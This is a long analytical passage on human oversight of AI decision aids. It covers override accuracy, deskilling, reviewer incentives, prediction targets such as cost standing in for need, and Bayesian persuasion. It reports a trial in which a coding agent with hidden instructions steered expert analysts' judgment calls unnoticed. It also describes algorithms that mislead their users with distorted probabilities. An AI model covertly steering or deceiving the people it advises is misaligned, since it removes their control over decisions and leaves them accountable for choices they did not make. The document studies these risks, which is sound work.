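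Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues (2025) address the same problem in *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance*. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* draws on their paper and lists examples from radiology, baggage screening, face matching and fake-review detection. It suggests that people responsible for a decision want to contribute to it and feel that approving everything is wrong. It also suggests that people underestimate accurate systems even after seeing the accuracy figures, and that they may reject advice from an AI that they would accept from a person.

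A small experiment on financial fraud suggests that people treat a system described as perfect very differently from one described as nearly perfect. Starke and Baber (2020), in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, asked 36 people to detect fraud, first alone and then with a system that highlighted important information. They told one group that the system was 100% reliable, another 90% and a third 80%, and gave the fourth group no figure. Only the first group followed the system consistently. Its median score rose to 100%, and its members took half as long and looked at half as many sources of information. In the other groups, people working with the system were less accurate than the system alone. The first group did well because the system really was 100% reliable. If it had made errors, they would have found it hard to notice them because they had halved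 their own search.

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive and then saw the answer of an AI that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. Their final answers were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a group without AI.

Such stubbornness can come from distrusting the AI or from trusting oneself too much. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) separated these two causes in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. In the first stage of their experiment, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true, and saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o that each one was. They were right 73.5% of the time, and would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had always followed the AI. But when the AI put the probability at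 50%, people were right 62% of the time, whereas following it would have made them right about half the time. When it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

The main cause was overconfidence. Participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1 points. An earlier study of radiologists found the reverse, so experts may need a different remedy from amateurs.

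In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues used these results to predict what would happen with a stronger system, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. Alone, it classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. If people saw its probability for every statement and had the final say, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. With GPT-4o, giving people the final say would raise accuracy from 73.3% to 74.1%. The prediction assumes that people would respond to a 90% probability the same way whichever system it came from. GPT-5.6 Sol is probably more accurate than 86.4%, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked by hand came from wrong or ambiguous entries in the answer key.

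*Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment with 127 participants. People who used a diagnostic aid consistently fell short of the best possible strategy, and they used the aid less efficiently as it became more useful.

### Are people right where the AI is wrong?

Two tests in 2026 measured how much people and AI could improve on each other's answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people questions that tested knowledge, reading of long documents and detection of deception. Software then chose between the AI's answer and the people's based on how confident each was. The chosen answers were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which ones.

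Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. They did not improve significantly on questions the AI got wrong.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items for *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. Raters judged whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe on some items and whether a model was being deceptive on others. The researchers took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer. The table applies the override formula to their results, as if the human answer always replaced the AI's. The raters without help saw no AI output.

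| AI system and help given to raters | AI errors corrected (h) | Correct AI answers spoiled (f) | Change from AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no help | 36.7% | 23.7% | −2.8 points |
| Sonnet, three possible answers | 20.6% | 16.4% | −3.6 points |
| Gemini, no help | 36.2% | 22.4% | −1.0 point |
| Gemini, task split into parts | 21.8% | 10.9% | +1.1 points |

With help from the AI, raters spoiled fewer of its correct answers but also caught far fewer of its errors. With Gemini, the reduction in spoiled answers outweighed the additional missed errors, and the raters were slightly more accurate than the AI. But both systems were only about 65% accurate, because the researchers had chosen tasks that were hard for models. Raters who catch 21.8% of a system's errors (h) and spoil 10.9% of its correct answers (f) improve it only if its accuracy is below 67%. At the same rates, they would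 lower the accuracy of a 90% accurate system by almost eight percentage points.

Choosing perfectly between Sonnet's answers and those of the unaided raters would have given the right answer 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 ways of choosing between human and AI answers, and on average these did 0.3 points worse than the better of the two alone. People were sometimes right when the AI was wrong, but neither they nor the software could identify those cases.

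### Missing errors and spoiling correct answers

People with automation bias follow advice too readily, while Agarwal and colleagues' participants often followed it too little, and one person can do both. Suppose a reviewer rejects 5% of a system's answers but cannot tell the right ones from the wrong ones, so that h and f are both 5%. If the system is 98% accurate, then in 1,000 cases she corrects one error, misses 19 and spoils 49 correct answers. Researchers who tested her only on wrong advice would conclude that she trusts the system too much, since she accepts 95% of it, but if they measured her overall accuracy they would conclude that she trusts it too little, since she scores 4.8 points below the system alone. She needs to get better at telling which answers are wrong, because telling her to trust the system more would raise her accuracy but leave even more errors in place.

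The physicians in the heart-sound trial made both mistakes, rejecting good advice early and accepting bad advice later. The mistake a person makes can also depend on the direction of the error and on who seems to have made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list with the exercise showed which of the five answers were correct, and the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers randomly attributed the suggested mark to a colleague or to an AI.

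When the suggested mark was too low, teachers who thought an AI had given it ended up about 0.3 points, or 22%, further from the fair mark than teachers who thought a colleague had. When the suggested mark was too high, its supposed source made no significant difference. The teachers had all the information they needed, so a lack of information cannot explain why they let the harsh mark stand more often when they thought it came from an AI. But the student was hypothetical, and teachers might take more care with a real one.

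### What a working override needs

A doctor can use her right to override well only if she has information about the patient and the system, the competence to judge it, and enough time. She also needs the authority to act, and the personal consequences of overriding must be tolerable. A more accurate system makes several of these conditions harder to meet. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers see the system's confidence and limits at the moment of decision, and that their training include cases where the system is wrong. Many oversight rules assume that people can oversee these systems effectively, an assumption the policy scholar Ben Green disputes.

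People lose information first when they stop looking for it, as Starke and Baber's participants did once they believed the system was perfect. An employer may then see little reason to keep paying for information nobody uses. If a hospital shows a doctor a risk score instead of the patient's full record, the doctor may never see the detail that would have made her doubt the score.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But skills gradually deteriorate without practice, and the cases in which people have to take over are often the hardest. Automation can therefore increase the need for training. Bainbridge also argued that if designers use a computer because human judgment isn't good enough, the person monitoring it has no good basis for rejecting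 its decisions. She called this "an impossible task". That is too strong for a doctor who has information the system lacks, but it fits a reviewer who sees the same data as the system and is worse at interpreting them.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of such a loss of skill at four Polish colonoscopy centres. Before the centres introduced an AI that points out polyps, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Within a few months of its introduction, the rate in examinations they did without AI had fallen by about a fifth, to 22.4%. The researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors to use AI at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

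Reviewers run short of time when AI gives them more work to check. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, an agency receives three times as many applications because applicants use AI, while better screening halves its error rate. The agency still approves 50% more harmful applications than before. Extra time doesn't guarantee attention, though. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour.

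An employer can pay people to stay alert, but the pay required rises as the AI improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research on this problem by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. Suppose, for example, that a reviewer earns a bonus for every case that ends with the right answer. Checking a case takes effort she values at 10 cents and catches half of the errors. If the AI is 90% accurate, checking raises her chance of the bonus by 5 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $2 per case to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is 99.5% accurate, checking raises her chance by only 0.25 points, and the bonus has to be at least $40. She would earn nearly all of that money on cases the AI got right without her.

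The employer could instead plant known errors and pay reviewers for finding them. This is cheaper and gives reviewers practice, but it prepares them only for the kinds of error the employer can foresee.

People can have the authority to override a system but risk too much by using it. If a doctor follows a wrong answer, she can point to the system's excellent record, but if she rejects a correct one, she has to defend her own judgment. Suppose the second mistake would hurt her four times as much as the first, through blame or damage to her career. To protect herself, she should override only when she is more than 80% sure the system is wrong. If she is 70% sure, she will follow an answer she believes is probably wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends that overriding carry no career penalty, even where managers judge staff by how many cases they process.

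This fear of blame seems to conflict with In-Mind's explanation that responsibility makes people override too much, though both may be true in different cases. A reviewer might change minor answers to feel that she is contributing, because a mistake there will go unnoticed. She might then follow the system in serious cases, where a wrong override could end her career. That would be a bad combination, but none of the experiments above tested for it.

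### Overrides as insurance

A defender of overrides can accept that they lower average accuracy and still want to keep them. Most people who buy fire insurance pay more than they get back, but buying it is still sensible. Similarly, the right to override may lead to more wrong answers in ordinary times but protect patients when the system breaks down or serves a bad aim, or when conditions change. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that rare but severe failures can be missed when looking at average gains.

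Whether this insurance is worthwhile depends on how well the reviewer catches errors and how much harm those errors do. Suppose a hospital uses a 98% accurate system for 1,000 cases a month, and once in ten years a fault cuts its accuracy to 50% for a month. The reviewer with an h of 50% and an f of 2% adds 240 correct answers in the bad month but loses about 1,140 over the other 119 months. Her overrides do more good than harm only if an error in the bad month is more than about five times as harmful as an ordinary one. That is plausible if the fault makes the system miss sepsis and its ordinary errors are mostly harmless. But if lack of practice has reduced her h to 10%, she adds only 40 correct answers in the bad month and loses about 2,090 over the others. Errors in the bad month would then have to be more than 50 times as harmful.

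The insurance argument therefore depends on how well people do when the system fails, and the evidence is discouraging. In the Ohio State University study of nurses and nursing students, performance fell sharply when the AI was most wrong. Shi and colleagues found that raters correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans for an AI agent without help, but only 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of AI help, although they got better at recognising safe plans.

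A hospital can let staff suspend the whole system but ask them to follow it in ordinary cases. Staff would then change few correct answers to wrong ones, and the hospital would still be protected against a lasting fault if somebody noticed it quickly. But this arrangement does little to protect a single unusual patient. It also requires doctors who can still do the work themselves, which is a reason to have them practise without AI even if they are less accurate that way.

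Predicting the wrong outcome is a separate problem because the override formula doesn't measure it. Suppose a hospital wants to give extra care to its sickest patients but uses a system that predicts which patients will cost the most. A doctor who gives extra care to a very sick patient with low predicted costs overrides a prediction that may be correct. If it is correct and the hospital scores her against actual costs, her decision counts as changing a right answer to a wrong one. Such overrides would still be needed however accurately the system predicted costs.

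### Waiting for a much better system

Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, are much less confident in human checks. They share Parasuraman and Manzey's view that people who monitor a reliable system become complacent, even if they are experts or have had training. The greatest danger comes from a system that is good enough to win people's trust but still makes serious mistakes. They would therefore generally let a system make high-stakes decisions only if it is significantly better than people at the task. They think that once a system is reliable enough, it hardly matters if people follow it without much thought.

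They make an exception for some weaker tools that draw on information people lack, because people stay alert when a tool is visibly imperfect. An experiment with 181 recruiters, which Buijsman also describes, gives this some support. Recruiters using an AI that was 85% accurate put in less effort and did worse overall than those using one that was 75% accurate.

Zerilli and colleagues prefer to divide a task so that software has full charge of the parts it does very well and people have full charge of the rest. At a border, for example, an automatic gate can check passports while officers handle the checks that machines do badly. Agarwal and colleagues tested a similar division in fact-checking. The AI decided the statements it was confident about, and people decided the rest after seeing the AI's probability for each one. The predicted accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 73.5% when people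 decided everything, and a second experiment broadly confirmed the prediction. With GPT-5.6 Sol, however, this arrangement would leave people only 13.9% of the statements and add less than half a percentage point to the AI's accuracy.

A weakness in Zerilli and colleagues' proposal is that a system can be much better than people without being nearly perfect. They cite a program that predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75% accuracy, against 60% for legal experts, as an example of software that may be approaching their standard. MAI-DxO has a far larger lead over physicians on the hardest diagnostic cases but is still wrong in 17% of them. A large lead can be a good reason to follow a system, but complacency becomes harmless only when serious errors are very rare. Meeting either standard in a test also doesn't protect a hospital if its patients later change or the system predicts the wrong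 thing. Zerilli and colleagues' threshold could justify giving up case-by-case overrides for a well-tested prediction, but the hospital would still need people who can decide what the system should predict and when to stop using it.

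## Goals and judgment calls with no single right answer

Even if a hospital's doctors no longer correct an AI system's answers case by case, the hospital can still decide what the system is for. One defence of human control rests on this division, in which people choose the goals and machines work out how to reach them. Anthropic says that people using its coding agent, Claude Code, decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. The division still seems to hold at the top of the leading AI companies. *rTaste* (2026), a study of AI agents' research judgment, cites a risk assessment by the evaluator METR, which found no evidence that any of four such companies relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets.

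Before a prediction system can help with a goal like "do the best for patients with a fever," someone has to turn that goal into a question with a measurable answer.

### From a goal to a prediction

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system whether doctors should give feverish patients antibiotics at once or wait two hours for a test result. Before the system can answer, someone has to decide which outcome to count, over what period and for which patients, and which options to compare. Suppose too that the system perfectly predicts all the figures in the table, which are invented and given per 1,000 patients.

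| What someone has to choose | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Deaths: 10 at once, 12 after waiting | Deaths and serious drug reactions: 19 at once, 16 after waiting |
| Time horizon | Deaths within 30 days: 10 at once, 12 after waiting | Deaths within a year: 31 at once, 29 after waiting |
| Patients | All ages: 10 deaths at once, 12 after waiting | Under 40: 2 deaths at once, 1 after waiting |
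| Options | At once (10 deaths) or waiting (12) | The same two, or a ten-minute test first (8) |

In every row, immediate treatment is the better choice under the first version and the worse choice under the second, though both versions fit the hospital's stated goal. Some of these choices are questions of value, such as whether to count drug reactions as well as deaths. Others may be made for convenience, since a hospital learns who died within 30 days long before it learns who died within a year.

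*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), a study of how prior beliefs bias data analysis, reports that researchers with the same data and the same question can reach opposite conclusions because they choose differently what to measure and whom to include. In one of its examples, two groups' findings each matched what the group had already believed. Someone who sets a goal but leaves these choices to others therefore lets them determine much of the answer.

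### Predicting cost instead of need

Many US health systems run programs that give extra care to patients with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so software helps choose the patients. As *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains, this software often predicts future medical spending as a stand-in for need. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial tool of this kind and found that Black patients were less likely to get into the program than white patients with the same need. White patients had better access to care, so their care cost more than that of equally ill Black patients.

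The tool predicted costs well, and it was equally accurate for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*. Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one will cost $12,000 next year and the other, who finds it harder to see a doctor, will cost $7,000. If a program admits everyone predicted to cost more than $10,000, perfect predictions guarantee that it admits only the first patient. With a less accurate predictor, the program would sometimes admit the second by mistake.

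*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls this problem label bias, which means training a model on a biased stand-in for what it should predict. People using the checklist assess whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs.

Obermeyer and colleagues found that correcting the bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, a result that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also reports. That figure may not hold elsewhere, because the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out.

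People set a reasonable goal here, but it gave them little control over who got help, because the choice of prediction target determined that. They could still fix the problem once they knew of it, and Obermeyer and colleagues went on to develop a fairer and more accurate version. But somebody first had to find the problem by comparing patients' scores with their illnesses. *AI health literacy* suggests that clinicians may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect too little past treatment rather than good health.

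Choosing a better prediction target still requires a choice between values. A program that offers extra care could select patients by how many chronic conditions they are predicted to have, which favours the sickest, or by how much avoidable cost they are predicted to incur, which favours those whom extra care can help most. Some very sick patients would get a place under the first rule but not the second.

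### When predictions are nearly certain

Even when a system predicts the right target, better predictions leave fewer decisions that depend on people's values. The doctors with thresholds of 10% and 40% disagree only about patients whose predicted risk lies in between. Suppose 250 of 1,000 feverish patients have sepsis. One system puts 400 patients at 5% risk, 400 at 25% and 200 at 65%. A sharper system puts 740 at 1%, 20 at 25% and 240 at 99%. Both are well calibrated, but the doctors disagree about 400 patients with the first system and only 20 with the second. If every prediction were close to 0% or 100%, they would treat the same patients, however each of them weighed a missed case against a needless course of antibiotics.

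If one doctor sees the stakes as very unequal, predictions have to get much closer to 0% before all three doctors agree. A third doctor might think a needed course of treatment does 500 times as much good as an unneeded one does harm. She would treat anyone with more than about a 0.2% chance of needing it, including the 740 patients at 1% whom both her colleagues send home.

Even with perfect predictions, someone still has to rank the outcomes. A man dying of cancer may prefer to go home without antibiotics even if he certainly has sepsis. He considers treatment worse than no treatment, so no level of risk would justify treating him. If a system predicts with certainty that an operation will give a patient three more years in good health and a drug will give her five years in pain, she still has to decide which she would rather have.

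If predictions are accurate enough, it no longer matters where a doctor sets the threshold for acting on a risk of illness. That is no great loss in itself, because doctors weigh missed illnesses against false alarms only when they don't know who is ill. But the threshold also let cautious and bold doctors act on their different values. Once it stops mattering, their influence has to come from choosing what to predict and which results to prefer. Many of those choices have no correct answer, so no record of accuracy can show that an AI system makes them better than a person does. People might be expected to rely on their own judgment for such choices.

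### Four coin flips and a recommendation

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of how experts handle judgment calls, which are choices where the evidence supports more than one defensible answer. Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), starts from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

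The 50 participants were professional analysts experienced in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.8, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). They studied a fictional farming cooperative that offered its farms a voluntary, subsidised advice service. Each analyst had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report.

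The analysts had five decisions to make, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Yield per operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Comparison method | Levels adjustment | Difference-in-differences |
| Farms covered | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Per farm |
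| Recommendation | Discontinue | Roll out |

Levels adjustment compares how productive the farms are after allowing for other differences between them. Difference-in-differences compares how much their productivity changed over time.

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants did not know about the coin flips, and none guessed.

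Choices like these can reverse a recommendation. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 6% but also raises operating costs by 4%. Yield per dollar rises by about 1.9%, so the service passes the board's test on yield per hectare but fails it on yield per dollar. Or suppose nine small farms each gain 5%, while a tenth farm that produces as much as the other nine combined gains nothing. The average gain is 4.5% if every farm counts equally and 2.5% if farms are weighted by production.

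On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More experience, more education or less trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence.

The agent's leaning on the final recommendation had a smaller, uncertain effect of 17 points. If the leaning made no difference, a gap that large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time. The leaning also raised the share of analysts who recommended a policy at odds with their own estimate by 23 points, but that result was even less certain. A weaker effect makes sense here, because the estimate and the board's test already point to an answer. But the analysts had reached their estimates through the four earlier decisions. The agent's leanings on those decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common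 recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Herdagdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the planned tests.

When the agent disagreed with participants who had already taken a side, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than participants whose side the agent supported. But on 77% of decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, KIberblick reports.

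Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, while only 15% mentioned the agent. The rest may still have known that it influenced them, since people asked to justify a choice give reasons, and a reason can be good whoever thought of it first. But a board could not have told from most of these explanations how the analysts reached their choices.

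Experts can also be wrong about what influenced them when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave property listings with manipulated prices to estate agents and students. The prices swayed both groups equally, but the students admitted it and the estate agents mostly denied it.

The trial has several limits. It used one task with synthetic data, the participants were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of professional analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which hardly matters for a 72-point effect but is another reason for caution about the 17-point one. The agent also had instructions to take a side, which an ordinary user's agent would not have. In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, Lasser (2026) notes that the task was low-stakes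 and fairly neutral in its values, and suspects that people are harder to influence when a task matters more to them.

Only 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 55% of those done without AI, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A cooperative would be unwise to go back to unaided analysts just to avoid the agent's leanings, because a serious coding error can make an estimate worthless, while a leaning only replaces one defensible choice with another.

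These gains concern the part of the work that can be right or wrong. The judgment calls can't be evaluated by counting errors corrected and correct answers spoiled, because neither option is an error. A reviewer checking the analysis for mistakes would have no reason to object to any of the four choices.

### Following a good argument

Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or went along. Going along seems more likely for the decisions on which analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But suppose the agent did persuade one of them. It argued that yield per dollar is the right measure for farms that have to pay their bills, and she agreed. If the coin had landed the other way, the agent would have argued that land is the scarce resource for farms, and she would have agreed with that. The trial suggests that such cases are common. The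 agent's leaning shifted choices by 72 points, so at least about 72% of the choices must have depended on the coin.

On one view, she has lost nothing. Both options were defensible, so she made no mistake, and she could give a good reason for her choice. People often take arguments from colleagues and textbooks, usually without hearing the best case for the other side. She would presumably have rejected a bad argument, although the trial didn't test that. Fischer and Ravizza's responsiveness requires only that she would have acted on a strong reason to choose differently if there had been one. There was none here, because the case for the other option was only about as good.

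On the other view, controlling a choice includes controlling which of the defensible options is chosen. According to Anthropic's summary, such decisions come down to the experience and values of whoever makes them. If a coin flip determines which measure an analyst defends, and she would defend either with equal conviction, then her experience and values did not decide between them. These analysts also didn't choose to rely on a coin flip, because they didn't know there was one.

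The second view is more convincing, at least for analysts who had already taken a side. An analyst who switched may have learned something from the agent's argument, but if the agent had been assigned her original side, she would probably have kept it and felt just as sure. The loss is smaller for an analyst with no view, because without the agent she might have used whichever method her university taught her, which she didn't choose carefully either.

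The persuaded analyst did not hear the argument for the other measure. A jury also listens to lawyers whose job is to take a side, but it hears both sides before it decides. According to KIberblick, the agent rarely explained why a competent expert might choose differently. An analyst who heard the best case for each measure before picking one could much more fairly call the choice their own.

It is also doubtful that the analyst should have chosen the measure. Whether a cooperative cares more about yield per hectare or per dollar depends on what its members want, which statistics can't determine. The board set a goal of raising productivity by 3% to 4% without specifying which kind of productivity it meant. It left that question to the analyst, who mostly let the agent decide. The board could therefore keep control of both the goal and the final decision while an arbitrary choice determined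 what the goal meant.

### The same leaning for every user

A human adviser who always prefers yield per hectare influences only her own clients, and another adviser may prefer yield per dollar. If 100 cooperatives each have an analyst with a different adviser, and the advisers' leanings are random, about 50 analysts will choose each measure. If all 100 analysts instead use one AI model that leans toward yield per hectare, and each follows it 86% of the time, about 86 will choose that measure. No single analyst has less control than before, but an outsider who sees 86 of 100 qualified analysts agree will probably take this as evidence that yield per hectare is the better measure. 凤凰网 reports that the researchers warn of such a false consensus.

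A shared leaning also makes second opinions less informative. If two analysts have advisers with independent, random leanings, they will agree on a decision half the time, and the board can infer from a disagreement that the question is open. If both use the same model and each follows it 86% of the time, they will agree about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). The researchers worry that this could weaken independent reviews of AI safety, where the reviewers may be using the kind of model they are assessing.

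How consistently models lean the same way is less certain. When the researchers gave the agent in the farming task no leaning, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. But in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI analysts could freely choose how to clean the data and which methods to use. Their conclusions varied about as much as those of human teams in similar studies, according to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a paper on the choices AI analysts make. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* used four models and a setting chosen to make their output more varied, and the results also shifted with the model and the persona the researchers gave it. An office where everyone uses one model with the same instructions would probably see less variety.

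*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compared the analytical decisions in models built by human researchers and by two AI agents. It found 32 decisions that appeared in the researchers' models but in neither agent's, and only four that were common among the agents and rare among people. Some of the 32 may have been rare among people too. Still, results can vary widely even when all analysts draw on a narrower range of methods.

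Lasser fears a "monoculture" of decisions that is prone to catastrophic failure, and objects that shared leanings give AI companies power that nobody elected them to hold. That power can matter even if the companies don't use it deliberately. When an adviser changes her mind about yield per hectare, a few clients notice, but an update that changes a popular model's preference may alter thousands of sound-looking analyses in the same week.

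The researchers suggest that agents present the strongest case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. The trial did not test the first idea, because every agent in it favored one option. The second may help only modestly, since most people who had already taken a side dropped it when the agent disagreed. Recording users' first views in writing would at least let a team count how often that happens.

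A board could also ask to see the result under every combination of the four analytical choices, which an agent can easily produce as 16 estimates. If 15 of them pass the board's test, the choices hardly matter. If eight pass and eight fail, the result depends on what "productivity" means, and that is for the board to decide. But the estimates cover only the choices somebody thought to list. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* tried to sort 1,120 items from the AI analysts' work into a fixed list of choices. About a third didn't fit, and in one example a decision missing from the list changed the conclusion.

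## Predictions that steer the person who decides

The agent in Anthropic's trial had instructions to argue for one option, but a system that reports only a probability can also influence the person who decides. Its designers choose what it investigates, how finely it reports the results and what its training rewards. Each of these choices can change what a doctor does, even if she keeps every right she had before, including setting her own threshold and deciding whom to treat.

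### Steering with the truth

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how a prosecutor can steer a judge without making a false statement. In its example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and both the judge and the prosecutor know this. The judge wants a just verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but he must by law report the full results.

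If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If he runs an investigation that always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30%. He gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent, and clears the other 40. An incriminating result therefore means a 50% chance of guilt, and the judge convicts all 60. At exactly 50% she could just as well acquit, but if the investigation incriminated 29 innocent people instead of 30, she would have a clear reason to convict all 59.

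The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but this doesn't help her, because convicting is still a best response to the evidence she has. Her verdicts are right in 70 of the 100 cases. She would get the same number right by acquitting everyone without hearing any evidence, so the investigation doesn't make her more accurate. It does get the prosecutor twice as many convictions as a full investigation would.

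The prosecutor's reports would also pass a test of calibration, since half of the people he incriminates are guilty and none of those he clears are. The surer the judge has to be, the fewer convictions he can get. If she convicts only when the chance of guilt is at least t, he can get convictions in at most 0.3/t of cases, which is 60% when t is 50% but only 33% when t is 90%. If every report had to establish guilt or innocence with at least 95% certainty, he could get convictions in at most about 32% of cases. Highly accurate predictions therefore allow little of this kind of steering, provided that the judge sees them in full.

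A well-meaning designer can also have a reason to blur a prediction. Suppose a hospital wants doctors to treat every patient whose risk of sepsis is above 10%, but the doctor on duty treats only those above 40%. A system estimates the risk at 5% for 400 patients, 25% for another 400 and 65% for 200. If the doctor sees these figures, he treats 200 patients. If the system instead reports a risk of 40.1% for those 200 and for 330 of the patients at 25%, he treats 530. The reports are still calibrated, but by his own values the harm from the 330 extra treatments nearly cancels the benefit of the other 200.

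Xu (2024) proves in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* that an organisation can gain by withholding information in this way from someone whose aims differ from its own. Requiring the most informative prediction, or requiring a person to make the final decision, can then make decisions worse by the organisation's standards. In the model, leaving a decision to the doctor helps the hospital only if his private information could move the risk either below both thresholds or above both. If the risk stays between the thresholds, from 10% to 40%, he would make a choice the hospital rejects.

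These proofs show what a designer could gain by steering the person who decides, but they don't measure how often designers try. They also assume that this person cannot get more information elsewhere. A judge who could order her own tests would be much harder to steer.

### An algorithm that learns how its user reacts

*Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) studies an algorithm that picks whatever number will lead a person to the decision its designers want. Unlike the prosecutor, it does not have to report what it finds.

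In one example, a loan manager underrates high probabilities, as psychologists have found people often do. He in effect takes the square root of the odds. If the true chance of repayment is 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1, but he acts as if they were 2 to 1, a chance of 0.67, and lends too cautiously. An algorithm that has learned this reports odds of 16 to 1, a chance of 0.94, instead of 0.8. He treats those odds as 4 to 1 and so acts on the true chance of 0.8.

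Xu and Dean state exactly when such an algorithm has full control. Let f(x) be the ideal decision for an applicant with features x, and let A(x) be the features that affect the manager's decision. After a recommendation n, he decides g(n, A(x)). The algorithm has full control if, for every applicant, some n between 0 and 1 gives

g(n, A(x)) = f(x).

The loan manager meets this condition because, for every decision between 0 and 1, some recommendation will lead him to it. A manager who never goes above 0.7 for a certain group does not meet it, since no recommendation would bring him to 0.8 for an applicant from that group. This fixed limit protects his control, but it also keeps him from choosing 0.8 when that is the correct decision.

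The algorithm can learn how the manager reacts without experimenting on him. Xu and Dean prove that, given the general form of his decision rule, it can often work out the details from a period when all its recommendations were truthful. This mainly requires applicants who looked the same to him but received different recommendations, which happens naturally when the algorithm uses more information than he does.

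This kind of steering could do some good. In another example, a judge is more lenient towards women than men. To get a decision of 0.4 for both a woman and a man, the algorithm reports 0.27 for her and 0.64 for him. The two defendants get equal treatment, but the judge bases his decisions on false numbers and takes responsibility for results that the designers chose. Xu and Dean warn of "accountability laundering", in which designers control the outcome while the person with formal authority takes the blame.

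Unlike the prosecutor's reports, these numbers fail a calibration test. If the loan manager checked the applicants marked 0.94, he would find that only about 80% had repaid.

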